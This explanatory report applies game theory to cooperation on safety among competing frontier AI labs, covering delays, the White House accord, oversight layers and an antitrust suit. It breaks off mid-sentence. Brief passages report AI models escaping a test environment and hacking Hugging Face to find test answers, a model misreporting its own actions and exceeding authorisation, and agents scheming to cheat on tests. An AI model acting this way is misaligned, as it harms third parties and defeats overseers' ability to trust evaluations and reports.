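# Network structure and the payoffs of cooperation among competing frontier AI developers

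## The players, the choices and the basic terms

A frontier AI developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI systems at or near the highest available capability. Only a handful exist. They compete for customers, researchers and chips, and each can raise or lower risks that it shares with its rivals and the public, such as criminals misusing a powerful system or its makers losing control of it. A lab cooperates on safety when it puts itself at a disadvantage, for example by slowing development, sharing safety findings or accepting outside inspection, to lower a risk that others also bear. Economists and biologists study when such cooperation lasts using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Whether it lasts depends largely on who can watch, supply, help or punish whom.

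Suppose a lab finds a fault in its newest model that its engineers can fix in three months, and a rival is close behind. If the lab delays the release to fix the fault, it alone bears the losses. It loses three months of sales and some customers permanently to the rival, and it may lose its lead. The repair benefits its own users and also people who never bought anything from it, since some failures would harm many people besides its customers. The rival benefits most, because it gains customers and is also safer. If the lab releases the model without the fix, it keeps all of the revenue, while most of the danger falls on others.

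*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this imbalance. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's stake, so one lab among three takes into account only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, but it keeps the whole benefit of arriving early. The model leaves out losses to people outside the industry, so a real lab presumably bears an even smaller share of the harm.

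Labs have faced similar choices. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model did not always describe its own actions accurately and sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised, according to *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI's rival Anthropic launched a new model the same day.

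Two months later Anthropic announced a delay of its own. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, described it as a delay of at least six weeks to training, not prompted by any particular incident. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described it as a delay to release. The difference matters because a lab that postpones only a release loses sales but can keep using the model for its own research. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling six weeks "very substantial".

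### The players

The labs make the choices that matter most directly. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists six companies that belonged in 2025 to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI was not on the list. Governments set the terms on which these companies compete. They can require tests, block releases, or prosecute firms for agreeing to slow down. They also race each other, since few want a hostile state to have the strongest systems first.

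Labs need chips and data centres to train models. Felstead notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has close to a monopoly on advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML on a type of machine needed to make them. Cloud companies rent out computing power, and some, such as Google, also train frontier models, so a lab's supplier may also be its rival. Evaluators are outside organisations that test models for dangerous abilities. They have the least power of these groups because they usually see only what the lab chooses to show them. It therefore matters that Anthropic, as Johnson reported, gave the evaluators METR and SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models.

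### Sharing, slowing and opening the doors

People use the word cooperation for at least three things a lab can do, and they cost different amounts and help different people.

Sharing safety findings usually requires the least sacrifice. A lab that tells its rivals how a model fooled a safety test spends some staff time, reveals a little about its methods and admits to a fault, but does not delay its own development. Its rivals benefit first, because they can avoid the same mistake, and then their users do. The lab that shared benefits only to the extent that a rival's accident would have hurt it too. It does not have to publish its capability research, which would give rivals the means to catch up.

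A developer that slows down loses time, which matters more the closer its rival is. Everyone exposed to the risk benefits, including competitors that did not slow down. Slowing down together is also legally awkward. When competitors agree to restrict output, American courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits, and Felstead warns that a joint pause could look like such an agreement. Courts examine most other agreements more fully and take their benefits into account.

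A lab that accepts inspection exposes its secrets and risks findings that force a delay. Governments and rivals mostly gain information about whether the lab is keeping its promises. Inspection lowers the danger only if somebody acts on the results. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, and Gan's model predicts that labs will race as fast under it as before because the reward for arriving early is unchanged.

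A single arrangement can combine these acts. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the findings, combining inspection with sharing. The weakness, Felstead points out, is that the models they tested were already public.

### Payoffs and three games

A payoff is what a player gets from an outcome, including money, competitive position and exposure to disaster. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Players can still be badly off in an equilibrium.

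Let labs A and B each choose to wait or to hurry, and rank the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's payoff written first. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best known of these games, the ranking looks like this:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B waits | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A hurries | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by hurrying whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B waits and 2 instead of 1 if B hurries. The same is true for B, so both hurry and get 2, though each would have got 3 if both had waited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) states the ordering of these payoffs as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation of hurrying alone (4), R is the reward when both wait (3), P is the punishment when both hurry (2), and S is the "sucker" payoff for waiting alone (1). Hurrying is defection in this game, meaning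 the act that benefits the individual but harms the group.

If the top two payoffs switch places, so that each lab prefers joint caution to a solo lead, the game becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

| Stag hunt | B waits | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A hurries | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The game now has two equilibria. Both labs wait in one, and both hurry in the other. Neither lab wants to cheat, and each hurries only if it fears that the other will hurry.

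In chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight at each other, the worst outcome of all is that both hurry.

| Chicken | B waits | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A hurries | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each lab would rather give way than have both go ahead, but would much rather the other gave way. In each of the two equilibria where neither lab randomises, one lab gives way and the other goes ahead.

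The practical difference between these games shows up when one asks what trust can do. Let p be the probability that A assigns to B waiting. Waiting is A's better choice when

p × R + (1 − p) × S > p × T + (1 − p) × P.

If the ranks are treated as amounts and p is the probability A assigns to B waiting, then in the prisoner's dilemma A expects 2p + 1 from waiting and 2p + 2 from hurrying, so no degree of trust is enough to make A wait. In the stag hunt, A waits if p > 1/2, meaning it thinks B is more likely than not to wait. In chicken, A waits if p < 1/2, so greater trust can lead A to hurry, because a lab that is sure its rival will be careful does better by hurrying.

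That inequality comes from *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), an early statement of the labs' problem that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while at OpenAI. They argued that competition could push companies into a race to the bottom on safety that the companies would rather avoid. They drew five remedies from the formula: labs cooperate more readily when they trust each other more (higher p), when joint caution benefits them more (higher R), when being let down harms them less (higher S), when they gain less by cheating (lower T), and when mutual defection would be worse for everyone (lower P). The paper also notes that anything that solves a prisoner's dilemma would solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. Drug companies profit from speed too, but the paper argues that they do not race to the bottom because regulation, liability and wary customers make them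 pay for more of the harm they do.

Askell and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis depends on at least a moderate advantage to being first, which might not exist. They also acknowledged that it treats caution as all or nothing, although real labs can be more or less careful.

Competition among AI labs can be modelled as more than one game. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI models behave in such games, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt and brinkmanship as chicken. A language model used in the study also sorted 1,612 catalogued AI risks, found real strategic interaction in 604 of them and matched each of those to three games on average. The model was told to be generous, so the overlap is probably exaggerated, but stricter instructions would be unlikely to eliminate it.

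The game may instead be a deadlock, in which both players do better when both hurry than when both wait. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs of this kind in each round, and the race becomes a dilemma only when the risk that builds up over all the rounds is large enough. Executives who disagree about the size of that risk may therefore disagree about which game they are playing, and one who believes it is a deadlock has no reason to want an agreement.

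### A public good with four players

Lower risk is a public good, a benefit that reaches others whether or not they contributed to it. Those who benefit without contributing are free-riding. Two-player tables don't show how tempting this becomes in a group, so experimenters use a simple game with money.

Four players each hold 20 units and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four, whoever gave. One unit in the pot therefore becomes 1.6 units for the group, of which the giver gets back 0.4. Here is what one player earns, depending on how many of the other three give everything:

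| Others who give all 20 | Payoff from keeping 20 | Payoff from giving 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8 |
| 1 | 28 | 16 |
| 2 | 36 | 24 |
| 3 | 44 | 32 |

A player always earns 12 more by keeping the money. Yet all four end with 32 each if they all give, compared with 20 each if they all keep it. This is the prisoner's dilemma with more players. In *Conducting interactive experiments online*, Arechar, Gächter and Molleman (2017) ran the game for ten rounds with 18 groups in American university laboratories and 62 groups online. In both settings, contributions fell over the rounds when players could not punish each other.

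In general, a player who holds ω units and gives x earns ω − x + β × (the sum of all gifts), where β is the return to each player from one unit given. The dilemma exists when β is below 1 and N × β is above 1, where N is the number of players. The effect of a larger N depends on the good. If the players split a fixed return, as they split the 1.6 here, each one's share shrinks as the group grows. But a safety finding is just as useful to one lab after five others have read it. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* describes a version with β fixed at 0.3, in which one unit given is worth 3 to a group of ten and 30 to a group of a hundred. The giver gets back 0.3 in both groups, so the larger total gain does not increase a player's own incentive to give.

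The game has no reward for being ahead. A player who gives 20 units loses only money, whereas a lab that waits three months might also hand the market to a competitor.

### Networks

In the four-player game every gift reaches everyone, but often a gift would reach only some players. A network is a set of players and the links, or ties, between them. A player's degree is the number of ties it has. If four labs form a ring and each shares findings with its two neighbours, every lab has degree 2. A's findings reach B and D directly, but reach C only if B or D passes them on. If all four labs are tied to one another, each has degree 3. If three labs deal only with the fourth, the fourth has degree 3 and the others have degree 1. The fourth lab is then a hub, a player with far more ties than most.

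The same companies form a different network for each kind of tie. Two labs that share no findings may buy chips from the same supplier and watch each other's releases closely. Some ties run one way, as when an evaluator inspects a lab that does not inspect it in return.

### Looking ahead or copying success

The models described so far are strategic, meaning they assume that players know their payoffs and think about what the others will do. Evolutionary models start from a population in which each member follows some strategy, and strategies that earn more become more common. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) interprets this process as either successful creatures leaving more offspring or people imitating whoever is doing well, neither of which requires anyone to look ahead.

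The standard equation, the replicator equation, applies to a well-mixed population, one in which every player is equally likely to meet every other. If x is the share of the population that waits, x changes at the rate

x × (payoff from waiting − average payoff).

If half the population in the prisoner's dilemma above waits, those who wait earn 3 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 2. Those who hurry average 3, and the population as a whole averages 2.5. The share that waits therefore changes at a rate of 0.5 × (2 − 2.5) = −0.25, and it keeps shrinking until almost no one waits. In the stag hunt, waiting spreads if more than half the population already waits and shrinks if less than half does. This threshold of one-half is the same as in the strategic model, but it now applies to the share of the population that waits rather than to one lab's belief.

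Strategic models seem to fit AI labs better than evolutionary ones, because labs employ strategists and lawyers and are too few to make much of a population. But imitation still plays a part. In the essay announcing Anthropic's delay, quoted by Johnson, Amodei wrote of "showing by example that responsible practices are possible" and of using market-like forces to spread them. This mechanism is evolutionary, and it works only if other labs can see that the example benefits the lab that sets it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for eleven days, jumped on the news of the delay.

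## The ties between labs and states at the end of 2026

### Customers, staff and owners

The most active ties among the American labs are commercial. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's lab, formerly xAI) all sell subscriptions to similar chatbots, so customers can easily switch. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that in late September 2026 Anthropic's draft prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors who pay such prices expect growth, which a lab that falls behind will struggle to deliver.

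The labs also recruit from the same small pool of researchers, which Amodei thinks pushes them towards caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he claims, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He is not a neutral source and gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible because a lab short of researchers has to consider what they want.

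Some companies also own parts of others. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and Amazon and Google began investing in Anthropic in 2023. A stake in a rival softens competition, but usually only slightly. Suppose Google owned a tenth of Anthropic and won customers from it worth $100 million in profit. Google would gain $100 million and lose $10 million on its shares, so it would still have a $90 million incentive to compete.

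### Chips and computing power

Besides ASML, TSMC and the cloud companies, the labs depend on American chip designers such as Nvidia. This dependence is lopsided, because a lab that loses its chips has to stop training, while a chip supplier that loses one lab can sell to another as long as demand exceeds supply. The American government has used this dependence against China by restricting exports of advanced chips. Amodei wants the government to keep those controls while it negotiates with China on safety. The two aims conflict somewhat, because each restriction gives China another reason to build its own supply chain, and the controls lose their force if it succeeds.

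### Evaluators and regulators

METR, one of the evaluators embedded in Anthropic, also investigated the most serious incident at OpenAI in 2026. An evaluator with inside knowledge of two rivals could in principle reassure each about the other, although confidentiality agreements presumably limit what it can share.

The American government's powers over the labs are harder to describe because it often acts without settled rules. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary government review of frontier models before release, 17 months after he revoked his predecessor's order on AI, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The government's other interventions that summer gave the labs less choice. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that two Anthropic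 models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, went offline for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

States have also passed laws on frontier AI. The lead sponsors of three such laws warned in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) that AI agents were scheming to cheat on tests and hacking real companies.

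### From a staff petition to the chief executives

An incident at OpenAI set off much of the year's cooperation. In July the company disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were searching for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking.

On July 28 more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means keeping AI capabilities from growing faster than safety work can match. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at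 Google DeepMind. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a post by the blogger thezvi, counted 1,224 signers and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the text.

Some signers went further than the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the prospect of AI rapidly improving itself to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for a coordinated slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). "Prisoner's dilemma" may be the wrong term, because people who would slow down if their rivals did, and who ask for a way to check, are describing a stag hunt, where a credible promise can help. But signing a statement requires little of the signers, and most of them do not decide when their companies train or release a model.

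On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive made the same case at length in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because a more capable group of agents behaving like those in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, but the other two proposals required other companies and governments to agree.

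*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three leaders of competing labs responded to the essay within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after it appeared, which was a surprise because he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

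The main problem was that nobody had named a speed, a date or a way to measure either. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposal was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

On September 15, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already tested each other's models in 2025. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), goes much further. It promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building artificial general intelligence first,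 OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. But OpenAI would judge whether a rival met those conditions, so no rival can rely on the promise.

### The accord, the Paris Call and the hotline

Trump brought a wider group together on September 29 to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

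The accord describes four layers of control for each company. First, the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. Fourth, an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they reveal. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

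The auditors report to the company's own board, so a rival can learn from an audit whether OpenAI is keeping its word only if OpenAI publishes it. Only the regular meetings connect the signatories to each other. The accord created no legal requirements and no penalty for ignoring it. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", Basu wrote, while Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

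The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. If OpenAI discovers a dangerous fault, the Paris Call gives it a channel for alerting Microsoft but not Google, whose models are much more like OpenAI's than Microsoft's are.

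Neither document deals with the rivalry with China, which worries Washington most. Amodei concedes that American labs can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. If they lead by eight months, they can delay by at most eight months in total before an unrestrained Chinese project passes them. In September, around the time of a state visit by China's leader, Xi Jinping, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it in his November essay. A hotline can stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but an agreement on pace would require each government to know how fast the other's labs are moving, which a hotline can't show.

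### What the law lets rivals agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement outright, such as limits on output, as illegal "per se", but they examine most agreements more fully under the "rule of reason".

How closely a joint pause resembles a limit on output depends on its design. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett devised, in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the others, once notified, stop work on similar models. Developers resume work once they meet set safety thresholds.

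If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract among the labs carries the most risk. Felstead thinks the labs could more easily defend separate contracts between each lab and a shared auditor that decides when to pause, though one lab's failed test would still halt another lab's work.

The law thus discourages the features that would make a pause hold: firm commitments, notice of other labs' test results, verification and consequences for cheating. Felstead points out that all of these help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

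Public safety may not work as a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings and bridges. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for people. Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient about AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people who never bought the product. A lab's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

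Legal risk of this kind can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, even if the labs' motives don't change. In the previous section's stag hunt, each lab got 4 if both waited and 3 if it hurried while the other waited. If we treat those ranks as amounts, waiting together is worth 4 − L, where L is the expected legal cost of waiting by agreement. If L is 1.5, waiting together is worth only 2.5, so even a lab that fully trusts its rival to wait does better by hurrying.

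### The waiver and the lawsuit

This is why Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Officials would not have to take part in the conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

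On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, so that subscribers get less for their money. They want triple damages and an injunction.

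According to Stan, the plaintiffs argue that the companies' leaders "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" an illegal deal. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies as acceptance, and they have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They also cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk. That argument will probably discourage other executives from asking permission.

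The weak point in the plaintiffs' case is probably the claim that the labs agreed to slow down. Several executives can say publicly that slower development would be better without promising one another anything, and a lab that slows down on its own breaks no antitrust law. Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work may help the plaintiffs more than the posts do, but labs can work together on safety without agreeing on speed.

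Opponents of an antitrust exemption do not trust the companies with it. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate free of antitrust law, because they could collude and stifle competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Amodei's company was leading the AI race when he proposed slowing it. Any rule that preserves the companies' current ranking benefits the leader, whether or not its fears are sincere.

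The two sides also describe the request differently. Amodei described it as a narrow waiver for conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes it as a broad exemption that would let companies pursue a coordinated slowdown. Some senators tried to add an exemption to a defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

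The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, questioned antitrust specialists for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most who answered wanted no antitrust exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One said industries had long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. An article in Lawfare raised the possibility of a safe harbour modelled on the exemption that already lets companies share cybersecurity information.

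Guidance would probably be enough to protect the sharing of safety findings, which courts already treat fairly leniently under the rule of reason. It would offer less protection to an agreement on speed. A letter from the Justice Department binds neither state attorneys general nor private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop at set danger thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon.

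### The map

| Between | Tie | What it carries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI | Rivalry for subscribers | Customers and revenue | Huamani |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Joint work since about August 2026 | Safety work | Stan |
| Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | White House Accord | Regular meetings on standards | Mascellino |
| Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Paris Call | Alerts about serious incidents | The Next Web |
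| Embedded evaluators and Anthropic | Outside evaluation | Employee-like access | Amodei |
| American government and American labs | Regulation | Voluntary reviews, export controls, delayed releases | PPC Land, Nolan |
| ASML, TSMC and the firms that need advanced chips | Supply | Machines and chips | Felstead's 2025 paper |
| American and Chinese governments | Hotline | Reports of incidents | Amodei |
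| American and Chinese labs | Race for the lead | Competitive pressure | Berkowitz |

Five of these companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, are American frontier labs, which makes ten possible pairs. The accord's meetings cover all ten. The joint work Lehane described covers three, which have the most to lose if the subscribers win in court. Commercial rivalry is also dense, so the labs with the most practice in cooperating take customers from one another every day.

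American and Chinese labs have almost no ties to each other. Neither the accord nor the work of the three labs includes a Chinese company. If a Chinese lab discovered a dangerous fault that American models shared, a warning sent over the hotline would have to pass through Beijing and then Washington before it reached OpenAI, and either government could delay or withhold it. The two countries' labs share some indirect suppliers, because so few firms make advanced chips and the machines needed to produce them. Governments have used those suppliers to hold back a rival, but nobody has yet used them to enforce a limit that both sides accepted.

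## What caution costs in a race

Without an enforced limit, each lab has to judge for itself how much it would lose by being cautious. That depends on how much time a careless lab saves, how much the winner gains and how likely carelessness is to end in disaster. The rankings from 1 to 4 in the first section don't measure these factors, but Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, built a race game that gives each of them a number.

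### The race game

Two developers race towards a prize, and in each round they either take safety precautions or skip them. The letter p, which stood for trust in the first section, now stands for the probability of disaster.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| c | Cost of precautions in one round | 1 |
| b | Market revenue in one round, which the developers split according to speed | 4 |
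| s | Speed without precautions, where a careful developer's speed is 1 | 1.5 |
| B | Prize for finishing first | 10,000 |
| W | Rounds a careful developer needs to finish | 100 |
| p | Probability that a developer that always skips precautions has a disaster and loses all its earnings | Varies |
| f | Chance in each round that others find out about skipped precautions, which costs the developer that round's revenue | 0 |

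Two careful developers split the 4 units of revenue and pay 1 each for precautions, so each earns 1 per round. If only one is careful, the faster developer takes 2.4 of the revenue and the careful one takes 1.6, keeping 0.6 after paying for precautions. Two careless developers earn 2 each.

The prize matters far more than this revenue. Han and colleagues count everything as an average per round. Two careful developers finish together after 100 rounds and get 5,000 each, or 50 per round. A careless developer with a careful rival finishes after about 67 rounds and takes all 10,000, or 150 per round. Two careless developers get 75 per round each. Careless developers keep their earnings with probability 1 − p, so the four payoffs are:

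- both safe: B/2W + b/2 − c = 51
- unsafe against safe: (1 − p) × (sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) = (1 − p) × 152.4
- safe against unsafe: b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6
- both unsafe: (1 − p) × (sB/2W + b/2) = (1 − p) × 77

If carelessness ends in disaster half the time, the row player gets:

| p = 0.5 | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 76.2 | 38.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer gains 25.2 by cutting corners if its rival is careful and 37.9 if its rival is careless, so fear of losing is a stronger motive here than hope of winning.

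When p rises above about 0.67, 152.4 × (1 − p) falls below 51, and a developer facing a careful rival no longer gains by cutting corners. The game then becomes a stag hunt.

| p | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Game | Trust needed to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 121.9 | 61.6 | Deadlock | No amount is enough |
| 0.5 | 51 | 76.2 | 38.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |
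| 0.7 | 51 | 45.7 | 23.1 | Stag hunt | 81% |
| 0.9 | 51 | 15.2 | 7.7 | Stag hunt | 17% |

The last column shows how confident a developer must be that its rival will be careful before caution becomes the better choice. Even at p = 0.7, where a developer has no incentive to cut corners against a careful rival, one that is 75% sure its rival will be careful should still cut corners, because being careful alone leaves it with almost nothing.

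### When carelessness spreads

Developers as a group do better with caution when 51 > 77 × (1 − p), which means when p is above 0.34. If the prize is so large that revenue earned along the way is negligible, the condition simplifies to p > 1 − 1/s, or p > 0.33 here.

The simulations test whether caution spreads among 100 developers, who tend to copy whoever earns more and occasionally try something new. If half of them are careful, a careful developer meets each kind of rival about equally often and averages (51 + 0.6)/2 = 25.8. A careless one averages (1 − p) × (152.4 + 77)/2 = (1 − p) × 114.7, which is higher until p reaches about 0.78. In general, when the prize is large, careful developers do better if p > 1 − 1/(3s). Economists call the strategy that does better against an even mix "risk-dominant", and in this model that strategy is more likely to take over.

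Between about 0.33 and 0.78, everyone would be better off being careful, but carelessness spreads. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and recommend regulation only there. They see no reason to restrain the race below it, and they expect developers to be careful anyway above it.

The dilemma zone contains two problems. Up to 0.67, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, and proof that a rival is careful would not make a developer careful too. From 0.67 to 0.78, such proof would be enough to make it careful. An outside evaluator who could vouch for both OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore get them to be careful only if both companies thought carelessness was very dangerous to themselves.

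Disaster probabilities this high follow partly from the assumption that precautions slow a developer by a third, and they seem remote from any real decision about a release. If precautions instead stretch a 46-week project to 52 weeks, a delay like the six weeks Anthropic announced, then s is 1.13 and the zone runs from about 0.12 to 0.71. When precautions cause less delay, a smaller danger justifies them, but a developer that is only slightly slower still loses the whole prize.

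The lower boundary also depends on counting earnings per round, which rewards finishing early as if the developers could move straight on to another equally lucrative race. If they care about their total earnings from this one race, two careless developers earn barely more than two careful ones, and with the same numbers the zone runs from about 0.01 to 0.66. The payoffs also leave out everyone outside the race. A risk that suits both developers may still be bad for the public, which weakens the case for leaving low-risk races alone.

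Exposure has little effect in this game. At p = 0.5, a careless developer with a careful rival gets 76.2 if it is never exposed and 75 if it always is, because exposure takes away only the round's revenue, not the prize. Later sections add penalties that go beyond the round's revenue. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which one developer's disaster destroys its careful rival's earnings. The boundaries didn't move, because the careful rival had already lost the race and had only 0.6 left to lose.

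### Answering in kind

A developer need not be always careful or always careless. It can start careful and then do whatever its rival did in the previous round, a strategy known as tit for tat. How well this works depends on the length of the race. Here is what a developer earns per round when p = 0.55:

| | 100 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 51 | 1.005 |
| Always unsafe, rival always safe | 68.6 | 1.09 |
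| Always unsafe, rival answers in kind | 68.4 | 0.91 |

In the short race, retaliation barely hurts the developer that cheats, because it comes too late to change the winner. The cheat gains half a step in the first round, and both developers then move at the same speed, so the cheat finishes first and takes the whole prize.

In the long race, the prize is only 0.01 per round, and developers earn mostly from regular revenue. A developer that cheats gains a larger market share for one round. Its rival then becomes careless too, and they split the market equally for the remaining rounds, while the cheat risks disaster throughout. Cheating therefore earns less than staying careful. With no chance of exposure, answering in kind is risk-dominant against carelessness when p exceeds 0.25, compared with 0.64 for unconditional caution.

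Whether the labs are in the long race or the short one depends on what their leaders expect. An executive who expects years of competition over subscriptions is in something like the long race and has reason to fear retaliation. One who expects AI to improve itself so fast that the first lab to reach that point stays ahead is in the short race. Amodei argues for pacing on the grounds that AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors. That is also a reason to think the labs are in the short race, where retaliation works worst.

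### More racers and more information

Adding developers makes the dilemma worse. If everyone is careful, each of N developers gets 1/N of the prize. If k of them are careless, those k split the whole prize. Adding up a careless developer's share over every possible k gives H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, and caution is risk-dominant only if

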